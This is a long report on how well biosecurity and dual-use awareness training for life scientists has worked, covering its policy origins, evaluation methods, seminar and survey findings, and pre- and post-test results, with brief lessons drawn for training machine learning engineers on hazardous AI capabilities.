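# What biosecurity awareness training for scientists achieved, and what it suggests for educating AI researchers

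## What the training tried to change, and how its effects are measured

Biosecurity awareness training teaches life scientists how to notice when peaceful research could help someone do harm, and what to do about it. Universities, governments and science academies have run it since the early 2000s. Most of the biologists it is meant for have never had anything to do with weapons, and the training is based on the idea that they will act differently once they see the risk. Some AI models have a hazardous capability, meaning they can do something that would materially help someone cause serious harm, or that could cause it directly. Courses for machine learning engineers, who build AI systems by training them on data, can be based on much the same idea as the biologists' training, so anyone designing one has reason to ask whether that idea held for biologists.

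### Dual-use research, biosafety and biosecurity

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but someone could also use its results, methods or products to cause serious harm. In the standard example, from 2001, Australian scientists trying to control plagues of mice altered the mousepox virus, and the new strain killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is harmless to people but related to smallpox. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, dates policymakers' attention to the dual-use dilemma from 2001.

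Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents, or their accidental release. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, deliberate misuse or deliberate release of those agents, and the misuse of knowledge about them. Gloves and air filters are biosafety measures and a locked freezer is a biosecurity measure, but none of them prevents the misuse of a published finding, which awareness training tries to address.

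Millett, Dando and Shang (2024) point out in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion* that "biosecurity" means different things in different languages and settings. On a poultry farm, it usually means keeping disease out of the flock. A good result from a "biosecurity course" may therefore have nothing to do with dual-use research.

### How education became policy

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Article IV requires member states to prevent these activities as well as prohibit them. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, a paper by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando for the 2006 conference at which members reviewed the treaty, tied education to that duty. The 1996 review conference, like the second and third, had asked for textbooks and medical, scientific and military courses to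 include information about the ban. Ten years later, Rappert and colleagues still described the practical activity that followed as modest.

The anthrax letters of 2001 made the matter urgent. They killed five people and sickened 17, according to the Justice Department (2010), which concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) notes that Ivins was a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute. Evans calls the investigation inconclusive about the attacker's identity. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that long before the case closed, official statements pointing to an American microbiologist had raised doubts about whether the public could trust scientists. The attack helped to produce the training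 policy, but if the Justice Department is right, the attacker was a specialist who needed no lesson on what anthrax can do. Awareness training is for well-meaning scientists, and it would be unfair to judge it by whether it stops a determined insider.

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2003 report from the US National Academies, made the case for teaching those colleagues. The expert committee's first recommendation was to educate scientists. The committee wrote that awareness of misuse varied widely and that most life scientists had had little contact with the subject since the early 1970s. Physicists, by contrast, had worked on government weapons programmes more or less continuously since the Second World War.

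The committee also needed education to make the rest of its plan work. It proposed that local biosafety committees review seven classes of worrying experiment before the work began. Researchers would start the process by stating on a form whether they judged their project to fall into one of the classes. A researcher who could not recognise a hazard would not flag the project, and it would go ahead without the extra scrutiny. The plan relied on self-governance for publication too, with scientists and journals reviewing papers for security risks.

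Treaty members took up codes of conduct for scientists in 2005. At the June meeting of experts, 23 scientific, professional, academic and industry bodies joined the discussion as guests, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In December, 87 member states agreed to encourage voluntary codes and left the details to scientists, the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct* reported. Among the governments that wanted more, Germany urged compulsory risk-management training in biomedical degrees. It also urged a licence for work with genetic engineering or disease-causing microbes, conditional on training in the treaty and in ethical decisions. The members did accept that a code works best when people know and understand it, which made teaching part of their policy on codes. Over 60 national academies had just endorsed a statement by their global network,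 IAP (2005), that had awareness and education among its five themes.

Treaty members singled out education again in 2011, and the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still lists limited awareness of dual-use potential among the obstacles to good governance.

### The main formats

Few scientists take a separate course on biosecurity. It is usually taught as part of biosafety instruction, a bioethics class, or training in the responsible conduct of research, which covers research ethics topics such as data, authorship and misconduct. The US National Institutes of Health has required responsible conduct training for holders of certain training grants since 1989. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) describes all three kinds of teaching and notes that they reach only some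 students, technicians and staff. By 2011, biosafety specialists had taken up dual-use questions most actively, while bioethicists, with a few exceptions, had hardly addressed them.

Lectures are the cheapest format to run, since one speaker can explain the treaty, the history and the rules to a full room, often in a single hour. In an online module, each person works through the same material alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* covers the mousepox experiment and the public reaction to it, and then poses discussion questions. Online courses can reach many people. For example, over 6,000 learners had taken one from the University of Bath and the consultancy Biosecure by early 2024, according to Millett and colleagues.

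In a discussion seminar, the scientists do much of the talking. Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, the best-known organisers, asked university departments for a slot in their ordinary research seminar series. Rappert and colleagues ask whether a teacher should give scientists an authoritative view, which suits a lecture, or help them work out a position from what they already know, which suits a seminar. Rules on storing pathogens can simply be taught, but it is harder to teach scientists whether to publish an awkward result.

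Team-based learning follows a fixed sequence. Students read the material beforehand, take a short test alone, and then take a test as a team, which forces them to defend their answers to one another. Finally, the teams work through a case. The University of Bradford produced a handbook that applies the method to biological security.

Bradford also launched a course in 2011 to train future teachers of the subject, and the US National Academies have run institutes for university staff in the Middle East, North Africa and South-East Asia, according to *Microorganisms*. These courses help students only if the teachers learn the material, find room for it in a crowded curriculum and teach it well. A test on the last day of an institute measures only whether the teachers have learned the material.

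There is good general evidence for the more active formats. The National Academies' *A Primer on the Science of Learning* cites strong support for methods that make learners solve problems and reflect, though most of it comes from studies of schoolchildren and undergraduates, and less is known about how young adults develop ethically. Some of the support is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on teachers' opinions and not on tests of students. In one survey of 101 university teachers who already used case studies, 91% agreed that cases helped students consider several perspectives, and 61% that cases helped them address ethical issues.

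### The four-level model

Millett and colleagues looked back over two decades of courses and found their overall and lasting impact difficult to assess, partly because "impact" covers several different things. A scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959 separates these into four levels. *Training With an Evaluation Framework* calls it the most widely used method for evaluating training. The examples below are invented.

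| Level | What it covers | A biologist | A machine learning engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | What participants thought of the training | A virologist rates a seminar on misuse as relevant to her work | An engineer rates a workshop on hazardous capabilities as worth the afternoon |
| Learning | What they know or can do afterwards | She picks out the one project in five that needs a misuse review | He picks out the planned training run most likely to give a model a hazardous capability |
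| Behaviour | What they do differently at work | She changes an experiment to avoid making a more dangerous strain | He tests a model for that capability before releasing it |
| Results | What changes for the organisation or the public | Fewer hazardous projects at her institute start without review | Fewer models leave his company with dangerous abilities that nobody has checked |

The higher levels are harder to measure. Participants can fill in a reaction form in two minutes, but results in this field are almost impossible to observe because an attack that did not happen leaves no trace. Evaluators instead use stand-ins, such as the share of projects that went through review. *The GIBACHT fellowship*, an evaluation of an international biosecurity fellowship, also acknowledges that the four levels are not clearly distinct. For instance, a report to a safety committee is both a scientist's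 behavior and a result for the institution.

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. People can enjoy a seminar without learning anything from it, or learn a lot but not change how they work because they face the same deadlines as before.

### Awareness, intention, conduct and reporting

Kirkpatrick's scheme is too coarse for misuse risks because it has no category for what people intend to do and does not separate reporting from other behaviour. Reporting here means telling someone about a hazard when they have the authority to act on it, such as a committee, editor, manager or regulator.

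The mousepox case shows that awareness of a risk does not guarantee adequate reporting. The Australian team saw the problem and asked colleagues whether to submit the paper at all, according to the introduction to the 2003 National Academies report. The journal's reviewers and editors then raised no concern about misuse. The team would have done well on a test of awareness, but a question in the Federation of American Scientists module is whether they should have done more to alert the proper authorities, beyond contacting members of what was then a small biodefence community.

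The 2003 report found that no national or international body had the authority or responsibility to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before it began. A biologist of that period could be aware of the risks and willing to raise them, and still have no proper place to do so. Low reporting under those conditions is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a course.

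Scientists' stated intentions are a poor measure of their conduct or their reporting. Ticking "I would report this" has no consequences, while a real report may delay a paper or strain relations with a supervisor. Conduct can also change without any report, since a scientist may drop a risky line of work without telling a committee. More reporting is not always better, because a course that leads people to report every routine experiment has probably made reporting less useful. A careful evaluation therefore also checks whether trained scientists can tell hazardous cases from harmless ones.

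Rappert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that an educator may want well-meaning scientists either to recognise a danger in their work or to change what they do. They thought recognition would be much easier to achieve with a broad audience.

### What each study design can show

A questionnaire after a lecture records reactions and opinions on the day, but without an earlier measurement it cannot show that the lecture changed those opinions. As with any survey, the results also depend on who responds. When the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed 10,000 of the association's members about biosecurity, only about a fifth replied, and the council warned against generalising beyond those respondents.

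A before-and-after test gives participants the same questions at the start and end of a course. Without an untrained comparison group, it cannot show how much of any rise in scores came from the teaching, since people also do better on questions they have seen before. Dropout distorts the figure further. At a workshop on research methods described in *Bootstrapping implementation research training*, 27 of 63 participants completed both self-assessments. If, hypothetically, those 27 had gained 20 points each and the other 36 nothing, the published gain would be 20 points and the true average under nine. Self-assessments are also limited because they measure how much people think they know, rather than how much they know.

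A later follow-up repeats the measurement after months or years. It is the only way to see persistence, meaning how much of a change remains, and the calculation is simple:

persistence = (later score − first score) ÷ (score after training − first score)

If a class scores 50 before a course, 80 at the end and 65 a year later, it has kept half the gain. Follow-ups can also measure behaviour. *Training With an Evaluation Framework* checked farm practices in southern India three months after a course. More often, evaluators ask people to report their own behaviour. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program*, a retrospective study of laboratory staff from 22 countries, relied on what staff said they had changed. Such reports can overstate a course's effect, because people who have just been reminded of the course tend to remember acting on it, and those who have forgotten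 it are less likely to answer.

Administrative records don't depend on memory. Committee submissions, incident reports and journal referrals accumulate whether or not anyone is studying them, and they record real decisions. But they don't show how many hazards could have been reported. If an institute logs 10 reports one year and 20 the next, its scientists may have become more forthcoming, they may have started twice as many hazardous projects, or a new rule may have made reporting compulsory. Only an independent count of the hazards can show which explanation is right.

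A randomised trial assigns people to training or no training by chance, so the two groups should differ, on average, only in the training. This design gives stronger evidence than the others that a course caused a change. Trained scientists may pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues, so it is often better to randomise whole laboratories than individuals. The events that matter most are also rare. Suppose one scientist in 50 meets a reportable hazard in a given year. A trial with 500 trained and 500 untrained scientists would then yield about ten hazards in each group. If the trained group reported six of its ten and the untrained group three, chance could easily explain the gap. Researchers can get enough cases by planting a hazard in a mock project and seeing who raises it, but this measures what people do in an exercise, with no paper or career at stake.

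## What scientists said: seminars and surveys since 2004

In October 2004 Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, and Malcolm Dando, of the University of Bradford's Department of Peace Studies, began holding seminars in British biology departments on the misuse of research. They used the seminars both to teach scientists about the subject and to record what they said. Several surveys followed. Few respondents seem to have taken a course on misuse, so the survey results are better evidence about untrained scientists than about the effects of training.

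### How the seminars worked

Dando and Rappert had interviewed some British life scientists in 2002 and 2003 and found little awareness of dual-use issues. A questionnaire therefore seemed risky, as they explained in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005). Scientists might misunderstand or dismiss the questions, and questions about weapons could put them on the defensive. A group discussion would instead get scientists talking to one another.

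The seminars' method came from focus groups, in which a moderator leads five to nine people through a set of topics. The seminars were bigger because they ran in departments' regular seminar slots. Rappert and colleagues put average attendance at 25 and noted that in some sessions many people never spoke. The advantage of a regular slot over a special event was that departments expected staff to attend whatever the subject, so the audience could include people who thought biological weapons had nothing to do with them. Students often came too, as did lecturers who ran ethics modules.

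Each session took about an hour. The organisers showed a slide with some facts and a question, tried to give everyone who wanted to speak a chance, and moved on to the next slide. The first questions were about the mousepox experiment. Should the Australian team have published it in the *Journal of Virology*? Should one of the researchers have talked to *New Scientist* about it? If the team had foreseen the danger, should it have done the experiment at all? Later slides covered codes of conduct and a national oversight committee like the one in the 2003 National Academies report, but the early ones prompted so much discussion that the organisers rarely got past the tenth.

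The seminar organisers revised their slides as the series went on. They had planned to find the point at which scientists would begin to worry, starting with the artificial synthesis of polio virus and moving on to the attempt to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. Audiences kept replying that somebody would do such work sooner or later, which made it pointless to ask whether anybody should. The organisers replaced those slides with one on the growth of American biodefence spending, hoping someone would question whether science was inevitable when funders choose what gets done. When that failed, they challenged the idea directly by comparing the money for tropical diseases with the money for likely weapon agents, which tended to end the discussion. It worked better to wait until someone brought up funding, and then ask how it fitted with the claim that nobody could stop the science.

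The visitors got more out of scientists by questioning them than by contradicting them, which is a useful lesson for anyone who teaches the subject. But the rewriting weakened the seminars as research, because departments early and late in the tour heard different questions and their answers aren't strictly comparable.

### Access in six countries

In Britain, the organisers contacted 85 departments at 75 universities, several of which had no seminar series. They then took the seminars abroad. The ease of getting a slot varied a good deal, and Rappert and colleagues treated it as a rough index of how much scientists cared about the subject.

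| Country | Seminars by late 2006 | How the organisers got in |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 25 | They wrote to the staff who ran departmental seminars, or went through people they knew |
| Germany | 1 | They held it alongside the British series |
| Netherlands | 4 | The national science academy endorsed the seminars and supplied contacts |
| South Africa | 7 | Chandré Gould, who had studied the country's former weapons programme, used her university contacts |
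| US | 12 | They relied mostly on personal contacts at major research universities and related organisations |
| Finland | 2 | The foreign ministry identified two universities, and both agreed |

The organisers had expected the Netherlands to be the easiest country and planned at least eight seminars there. The academy wrote to the directors of research schools on their behalf, and the project paid the travel costs, but a year later they had arranged only four. They suspected that the people they contacted saw little relevance in the subject. In South Africa, where they had worried about not knowing the country, only one of the research-active universities they approached declined, and 249 people attended over two weeks. A well-connected local organiser seems to have mattered more than an official endorsement, although two countries are too few to be sure.

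These differences also limit what anyone can conclude from comparing countries. Nearly all the American hosts received biodefence research money, and one Finnish audience included government officials, so neither was a typical group of biologists.

### What the audiences said

In most groups, fewer than 10% of participants had heard of the mousepox experiment, which security specialists had been discussing for years. Participants in the early British sessions almost never mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention, and those who did rarely understood it. Few people seemed to think that bioterrorism was a substantial threat or that research like theirs contributed to it. Across 24 British seminars, only 19 people volunteered any information about misuse, weapons history or arms control, and three of them got it wrong.

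Most of those who spoke supported doing the contentious experiments, opposed limits on publication and doubted that anyone could usefully review projects in advance. Dando and Rappert counted how often each argument came up in 15 of the early sessions. The dominant argument against advance review was that somebody would do the experiment anyway. One participant compared preventing it to "trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". People argued against restricting publication more than ten times by saying that the information would get out by another route, and equally often by saying that they had to publish to get grants and promotion. A national review system drew the longest list of frequent objections. Participants said that nobody could judge the dangers objectively, that harmless research would suffer, that the people who mattered would evade the system, and that British biology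 already had too many rules.

Scientists can oppose a rule and still be aware of the risk. A virologist could know the mousepox story well and think the journal was right to publish it. The stronger evidence for low awareness is that nobody at the seminars explained how a finding from ordinary biology might contribute to a weapon, even to dismiss the idea, and hardly anyone mentioned that many leading journals had already begun to review papers for security risks.

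At one of the last British seminars, by contrast, most of the participants' comments favoured limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. A professor who had hosted an earlier session had asked the organisers back to meet this group, made up largely of first-year biology students. Many of the questions were irrelevant to the group because the organisers had refined them to probe the objections of specialists.

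A scientific career may teach people to resist controls, but one group is too little evidence to show this. First-year students have no grants or publication records to protect, and they may be more willing to agree with what they think the visitors believe. The contrast still matters for course planning, because a session designed to unsettle professors may do little for undergraduates.

Audiences abroad mostly resembled the British ones. Dutch scientists seemed slightly more willing to consider restrictions, and people in two of the four Dutch sessions had misgivings about publishing the mousepox result. South African opinion varied by institution. Two of the seven audiences were overwhelmingly receptive to new policies and three were overwhelmingly critical. People in five of the seven also questioned the organisers' motives. The critical audiences tended to see bioterrorism as an American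 preoccupation that the visitors were promoting, which suggests that who does the teaching can matter as much as the content.

Several people in a typical American session could add facts about biosecurity policy, whereas hardly anyone in Britain could. Yet the American audiences answered the main questions in much the same way as everyone else. This is a reason to doubt that facts alone would have changed British scientists' opinions, although the comparison is imperfect because Americans with biodefence grants had an interest in seeing the work continue. Rappert and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect much from adding one lecture to a standard course.

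### How many seminars, and what they can show

By late 2006, Rappert and colleagues had counted 51 seminars with about 1,500 participants in six countries. A later account of the series gives 90 seminars in 13 countries, which would mean the seminars continued well after that.

Rappert and colleagues concluded that the seminars were an effective way to raise awareness. In a narrow sense they must have been, because most people arrived without having heard of the mousepox experiment and then spent part of an hour discussing it. That does not show whether anyone remembered it a month later or thought differently about their own work, and the organisers did not measure opinions before and after a session. Dando and Rappert also acknowledged that they had gathered their material from different people at different times. They had never directly asked anyone the six questions they used to organise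 their analysis, and instead worked out the answers from the discussion.

The counts of arguments also cover only the people who spoke. Fifteen sessions of average size would have held about 375 people, so an argument that came up 12 times came from roughly 3% of them. Many of the others may have agreed, but the recordings can't show that, or whether anyone changed their mind without saying so.

The organisers thought the format was inefficient because two academics had to travel to reach about 30 people. In March 2006 they recorded a session at the New York Academy of Sciences for free use online. They also worked with Marie Chevrier of the University of Texas at Dallas to turn the seminar into a role-play for ordinary classes, with parts such as an eminent professor, a police officer and a science reporter. The 22 people who tried it reacted well, which is a result at Kirkpatrick's level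 of reaction. However, playing a part did not make it easy for a graduate student to contradict a confident professor.

### The American survey of 2007

The seminars produced arguments but few numbers. The main early source of numbers is the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), its joint project with the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association randomly selected 10,000 life scientists from its members with working email addresses and contacted them between August and October 2007. Of these, 1,954 answered at least some of the questions and 1,570, or about 16%, finished the survey.

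Of the 1,744 people who answered the question, 260, or 15%, said they had been worried enough about dual-use research to take action, although no government rule or guideline called for it. This was more than some committee members had expected. Some respondents had broken off collaborations, and others had decided against a project or had not communicated their results. Much of this happened while they were designing research, choosing partners or first discussing their findings, so a count of altered or withdrawn papers would have missed it.

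It is probably also higher than the true figure for American life scientists. If none of the people who ignored the question had taken action, the 260 would make up only 2.6% of the original 10,000. That assumption is extreme, but the survey seems to have attracted people who were already close to the subject. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly. The committee estimated that fewer than 10% of the country's life scientists could legally be working with them at the time. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* lists several possible reasons for the mismatch, including that some people did the work before registration became compulsory and that others didn't know which agents were on the list. Scientists with biosecurity experience may also have been more likely to reply.

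Not every change in conduct is an improvement. A few respondents described foreigners as potential security risks, and the committee was concerned that this might explain some of the broken collaborations. A scientist who stops working with a foreign colleague because of a vague suspicion is responding to dual-use concerns, but probably isn't making anyone safer. The committee said that further research should find out whether such changes were helping security or harming science. It also recommended studying how well existing education programmes worked, which its own survey had not answered.

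The respondents' views on policy were much like those of the seminar audiences. Only 21% supported restrictions on publishing findings because of their dual-use potential, and 26% wanted more federal oversight. Support was far higher for measures that scientists would run themselves, and 82% thought professional societies should have codes of conduct covering dual-use research. Two-thirds, however, did not know whether the societies they belonged to had such a code. Majorities also favoured lectures and materials for students (68%) and compulsory training for scientists (55%).

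The survey also gives some evidence on whether researchers can recognise a hazard, which the 2003 National Academies plan depended on. Eighty-two respondents with active research projects said their work fell into one of seven categories of experiment that a US government advisory board had singled out for possible special review. About 30% of these 82 did not consider their research dual-use. They were not necessarily wrong, because the categories were meant only to identify work for a closer look. But if a form had asked only whether their project was dual-use, they would have answered no and their work would not have been examined further.

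### Switzerland and research without pathogens

The Swiss Academy of Sciences set out to write a code of conduct but produced a brochure instead. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes how the academy consulted 46 scientists, 28 of them senior, in three discussion sessions and a panel debate. Most doubted that a code would be useful. Many found the existing examples restrictive and negative in tone, and many asked how a code would be enforced. Almost all preferred awareness raising and open discussion, and most said they would welcome training.

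Awareness of misuse depended on what people worked on. Scientists who handled dangerous infectious agents said they already considered misuse when they designed experiments and that it came up regularly in their laboratories. So did some synthetic biologists, who try to make living things easier to engineer. Scientists in other areas rated awareness as low among their colleagues and students, and among the biosafety officers and institute managers a worried researcher might turn to. Only one of the more than 30 institutes represented had its own guidelines on misuse. Graduate students said their university courses had left misuse out, even when they covered biosafety and scientific integrity.

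These findings reflect what 46 volunteers believed about themselves and their colleagues. People who give up an afternoon to discuss misuse are likely to be more interested in it than average, so if anything the sessions made the Swiss research community look more aware than it was. The sessions also can't show whether the volunteers preferred education to rules because they thought it worked or because it was the measure least likely to get in their way.

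The divide between pathogen researchers and other scientists has grown more important because synthetic biology has spread the risk of misuse well beyond pathogen laboratories. *The Dual-Use Education Gap* (Vinke, Rais and Millett, 2022) starts from this observation and examines life scientists' awareness of, and education about, dual-use research that does not involve pathogens. If training is limited to people who handle dangerous microbes, it will mainly reach scientists who, on the Swiss evidence, already think about the problem.

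### What scientists expect of each other

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked scientists how often a typical researcher in their field should consider a risk, then how often they considered it themselves. Comparing the two answers let them judge each scientist by that scientist's own standard, so they didn't have to decide how much awareness is enough.

Greene and colleagues ran the survey in early 2022 at one leading American research university, among people who directly manipulate DNA or RNA in organisms, cells or viruses. They contacted 347 people and received 183 responses, but discarded 56 from people who rushed or failed attention checks, which left 127. To keep the survey short, they randomly assigned each person to questions about laboratory accidents, the deliberate misuse of laboratory materials, or the release of information that others could misuse.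 A smaller fourth group answered different questions. The table combines the survey's figures for faculty and more junior researchers.

| Risk | Had attended training mainly about it | Considered it at least as often as they thought a typical colleague should | Agreed at least slightly that considering it was unofficially their responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 70% | 7 of 25 | 71% |
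| Deliberate misuse of materials | 13% | 2 of 31 | 82% |
| Release of information | 7% | 8 of 28 | 93% |

Almost everyone thought that a typical researcher should consider all three risks at least once a year. But when junior researchers were asked how often they had considered misuse and information release in their own laboratory, the most common answer for each was never or almost never. Most also said that these two risks never or almost never came up in their lab meetings.

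No more than 37 people answered about any one risk, so the 13% amounts to four or five people and the 7% to about two. The training question also covered only courses devoted mainly to the risk, so a scientist who had spent 20 minutes on misuse during a research ethics course could fairly have answered no. Even so, only a very large error could turn either figure into a majority. Greene and colleagues also argue that people who did not reply were probably busier or less interested, in which case the true picture is worse.

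A more charitable reading of the gap is that participants saw little risk in their own work. Most worked with fairly low-risk organisms, and in 71 of 91 answers they said that carelessness in their laboratory could do little or no harm. Someone who studies harmless yeast may think that a typical colleague ought to consider misuse every year and still see no reason to do so personally. Greene and colleagues reply that dangerous information need not come from dangerous organisms. People who have had no training and never discuss the subject are also poorly placed to judge how safe their own work is.

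On the whole, the participants had a sense of responsibility, although the junior researchers were divided over whether considering the risks was officially part of their job. Most thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from considering these risks, and only seven thought that they encouraged it. Participants also expected information risks to be harder to deal with as a project went on, with the average rating on a five-point scale of burden rising from 2.4 at the design stage to 3.3 at the writing stage. By then a scientist has a result to publish and a career that depends on it. Teaching scientists to ask about misuse when they plan a project therefore demands less of them than teaching them to hold back a finished paper.

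### Does low awareness mean that training failed?

In 2005, British biologists had not heard of the mousepox experiment. Swiss graduate students had learned nothing about misuse in their courses. In 2022, most junior scientists at a leading American university had hardly ever thought about misuse in connection with their own laboratory. Most of these people had apparently not received awareness training, so the findings do not show that two decades of such training failed.

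A general survey of scientists can reveal little about how well a course works. Suppose that 10% of scientists know about dual-use research, and that a superb course raises that to 90% among those who take it. If one scientist in ten takes the course, awareness across the profession rises to only 18%, compared with 10% if the course is worthless. A survey with a 16% response rate could easily miss that difference, and whoever ran it might report that awareness remained low in either case.

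Comparing trained and untrained people within the same survey would be more informative, but only a handful of Greene and colleagues' participants had been trained on misuse and information release. A larger sample would help, though scientists who choose to attend a course on misuse probably differ from their colleagues beforehand. The studies also can't be combined to show a trend, because they differed in their questions, the kinds of scientists they covered, and the countries where they took place.

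The surveys do suggest that teaching failed to reach many scientists. The treaty's members had been asking for such teaching since well before 1996, and Dando and Rappert concluded from their seminars that whatever Britain had done about it had not been very effective. In 2011 the National Research Council found that dual-use education reached only some of the people it was meant for, and in 2024 Millett and colleagues still described the efforts as fragmented. Counting what universities offer, as one review of 142 European degree courses set out to do, shows more directly whether teaching is delivered than testing what scientists know, although including a topic in a syllabus doesn't guarantee that anyone learned it. Of Greene's participants, 70% had received training on accidents, which shows that universities can reach most of their researchers when a course is compulsory, as biosafety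 training generally is.

Reaching more people with training may not be enough, however. Greene's participants considered accidents more often than the other risks, which could be because training helps or because accidents are easier to imagine. Yet despite their training, only seven of 25 considered accidents as often as they thought a colleague should, about the same proportion as for information release, on which hardly anyone had been trained. This suggests that wider training on misuse would leave a good part of the gap in place, though it doesn't prove that biosafety courses fail, because the groups are tiny and people may set themselves a higher standard for accidents.

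### Is ignorance the real problem?

Some social scientists think awareness training misdiagnoses the problem. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) found that policy on synthetic biology treats research as something a malicious outsider could pick up and use. On that view, scientists are the weak point because they pass on dangerous knowledge without realising it, so education is the natural remedy. Marris and colleagues object that this casts scientists as "naive dupes".

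They also think it misdescribes the danger. Much of what a biologist knows is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't get it from a journal article. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, and studies of its attempt suggest that it lacked this hands-on skill. State programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq needed different teams for research, production and testing, and struggled to make them work together. Marris and colleagues also argue that whether a result is dangerous depends on who has it and in what setting, so nobody can sort experiments into safe and dangerous ones by the science alone. And the focus on outsiders draws attention away from military funding and from insiders such as Bruce Ivins, the army scientist in the anthrax case.

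Scientists may not cooperate with educators who treat them as fools. Marris and colleagues cite interviews by Caitriona McLeish and Paul Nightingale, who found British scientists far more willing to give time to biosecurity when others saw them as guardians. Marris and colleagues also want more attention to institutions and politics, so that the burden does not rest on the conscience of individual researchers.

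The seminar recordings partly support this criticism. Participants said between five and ten times in 15 sessions that publishing a risky experiment did little harm because other laboratories would struggle to repeat it from the paper. This is close to the argument about tacit knowledge, though hardly anyone in these audiences had heard of mousepox. Scientists can be unfamiliar with the security debate and still have a sensible reason to think that security specialists exaggerate.

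Supporters of education can answer that most participants had not thought the question through. Many in the same seminars claimed that once someone has done an experiment, everyone with the right skills will soon know how to do it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that papers are difficult to replicate. People who have never considered either claim can't weigh one against the other. Marris and colleagues attribute a similar argument to advocates of dual-use teaching, who say that scientists need to know about the risks before they can have an informed discussion with the security community. Marris and colleagues consider education worthwhile as one part of a larger strategy, but they object to how its supporters frame it.

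Some experts are also unaware that their work could be misused. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes researchers at an American drug company who had spent years building AI models to predict whether molecules were toxic. They had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but had not considered that someone could use such models to design weapons until a security conference invited them to speak about it. In 2022 they published a warning to their colleagues. The invitation did what awareness training is supposed to do, for people who already had the technical expertise to see the problem themselves. The article still argues that better training is not enough unless policymakers also attend to the social setting in which scientists work.

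The drug company's researchers lacked only the idea that their work could be misused. Most of the scientists in the survey by Greene and colleagues already accepted an unofficial responsibility for the risks, but thought the system they worked in discouraged them from acting on it. Telling them again that research can be misused would add little. Greene and colleagues recommend that training also make clear whom to call about an unfamiliar risk, and that scientists feel safe calling. Some of the Swiss participants suggested changing the incentives by having funders give extra money to projects that study their own biosecurity risks.

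## Tests before and after training, and how long the gains lasted

Course organisers, unlike the people who ran these surveys, question scientists who have just been trained. They usually ask whether participants liked the course, and many also set a short test at the start and end. Participants nearly always liked it, and their scores usually rose. Organisers seldom tested people again months later. The most useful figures on how long the gains lasted come from Azerbaijan. The training there taught laboratory staff to handle dangerous pathogens safely and securely, which differs from teaching scientists to notice that their research could be misused.

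### What participants thought of the courses

Giulio Mancini and James Revill tried out lectures on biosecurity and dual use at universities around Europe, in a joint project of the Landau Network-Centro Volta in Italy and the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre. Approval reached 99% on questionnaires that students filled in only after the lecture. Their report, *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm*, describes students and staff as generally unaware of the subject but interested in discussing it. It also says educators would need new ways to measure whether such teaching succeeds.

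Mancini later collected much more data for his doctorate at Bradford. In *Education and Security*, Mancini (2016) evaluates courses in several countries. He had helped to run many of these courses. In EUBARNet, a series of seminars for life science students at European universities, 89% of 180 students found the topics very or quite interesting and 91% would recommend such a seminar. In a larger international network of seminars that he calls Project 18, 89% of 453 students agreed that the quality was high.

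Other organisers got similar results. In Thailand, 97.6% of 380 participants in laboratory safety workshops said that the workshop was useful or that they could apply it at work. *The GIBACHT fellowship* reports that participants in the year-long international programme rated its content 4.63 out of 5 on average and its teaching methods 4.59.

Ratings this high and uniform are little help in choosing between courses. They may also reflect the teaching more than the subject. Several professors told Mancini that students responded to case studies and group work, and one said the subject made no difference. Another doubted that students enjoyed the topic much, though they didn't reject it.

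Some participants rated a course highly and still did badly on the test. *Implementation and evaluation of a training program* (Johnson, Akhundova and colleagues, 2015) describes American-funded training for doctors, vets and laboratory staff in Azerbaijan. Nobody rated the epidemiology courses poor or below average, yet the median score at the end was 69% for health ministry staff and 54.5% for veterinary staff, both below the programme's pass mark of 70%. The trainers found that the material was new to most of the trainees, who did not routinely use it in their jobs. Dual-use questions are also new to most biologists and not part of their routine work, so a popular seminar on misuse could easily end in low test scores too.

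The Mancini questionnaires also suggest that some students had met the subject before. Of the EUBARNet students, 70% said they already knew something about the potential "hostile use" of the life sciences, as did 60% in Project 18. These figures look far higher than the small share of Rappert and Dando's audiences who had heard of the mousepox experiment, but it is much easier to know that someone could misuse biology than to know a particular case. The students also answered after a seminar that had just told them about such misuse. Mancini writes that majorities in all his projects thought no other course covered the subject. His own table supports this for EUBARNet (61%) but not for Project 18 (24%).

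### What happened to test scores

The main results from tests and self-ratings outside Azerbaijan are as follows.

| Course | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day workshops in Thailand | 437 before, 399 after | To define terms such as "biosecurity" in their own words and explain risk assessment | Scores rose by about 10 marks |
| GIBACHT fellowship | Fellows at each workshop | Questions on topics the workshop covered | Over 85% clearly improved |
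| Workshops for laboratory leaders in Guinea | 4 of 11 | To rate their own understanding of managing biological risks | The average rose from 2 to 4 |
| Workshops for laboratory staff in Guinea | 16 of 20 | The same | The average rose from 1.75 to 3.25 |
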